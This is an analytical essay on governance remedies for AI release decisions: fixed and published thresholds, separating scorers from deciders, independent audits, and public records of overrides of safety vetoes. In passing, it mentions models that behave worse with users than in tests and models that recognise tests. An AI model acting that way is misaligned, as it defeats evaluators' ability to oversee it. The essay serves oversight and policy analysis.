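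The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken as AI improves. It describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer can use the monitoring and investigations to check the audit. If a model behaves worse with vetted users than it did in tests, the developer should lower its alignment score before considering a wider release. This check comes too late to prevent harm that takes only a single misuse, so it can't replace a cautious first score.

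### How far procedural remedies would help

The simplest protection is to fix and publish the numbers in advance, which prevents a developer from choosing a veto margin after seeing the score, or at least makes the choice visible. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both published their rules and later changed them. Publication could also lead staff to improve the filters on exactly the requests in the cyber test, with little gain in protection elsewhere. The developer should therefore publish the scales, weights and veto lines, but keep the test questions secret and lodge them with an auditor before testing starts. This would also meet Anthropic's objection to tests specified in advance, since the developer could replace an outdated test without changing the threshold.

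Having different people assign the scores and set the thresholds would also remove the temptation to adjust either to suit the other. Neither company does this fully. At Anthropic, the two officers who decide on releases also propose changes to the policy, although the board must approve these. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group and decides on both releases and changes to the framework, although the board can reverse these decisions.

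Publishing the veto threshold makes it somewhat harder to keep scoring separate from the release decision, because scorers who know that the threshold is 50 also know that a 49 will trigger the veto. Scorers could instead report raw results, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, and let others convert these to the 100-point scale with a fixed formula. This works less well for alignment evidence, where much of the score depends on judgement.

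Outside review could address the remaining conflict of interest if the reviewers are independent and the company has to wait for their comments. Anthropic's rules on independence are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers may have no close personal relationships with its staff. But the company asks for comments within 30 days of sending the report, and its board can consider the report before they arrive. The reviewers can embarrass Anthropic, but they can't stop a release. Williams and Freund conclude that the policy still relies largely on self-reporting.

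In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Stein-Perlman writes that the company ignored this commitment, and regards the 2025 wording, under which OpenAI seeks outside testing if it thinks a deployment warrants it, as weaker but more honest. A release rule could make the audit a condition by keeping a model in the lowest class unless it has an outside score on each criterion that carries a veto. Outside testers would still have to deal with models that recognise tests, and would need enough access and time to design their own tests.

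The last remedy is a public record of every override. Each entry would give the class the rule assigned, the class the board chose, who approved the change, their reasons and an expiry date. A company with no legitimate way to overrule a veto will be tempted to adjust the score or the threshold, which is harder to detect. An override leaves both intact, and readers can count how often it happens and see, for example, that a veto overruled five times out of the last six isn't governing the board's decisions.

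Karnofsky doubts that admissions of this kind have much effect. Early proposals for if-then commitments included escape clauses, under which a company that went ahead despite the danger would openly say so. He now expects that invoking one would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they can drop commitments that become inconvenient. He may be right about a single dramatic announcement, but a routine record is meant only to let directors, auditors and regulators compare what the rule recommended with what the company did.
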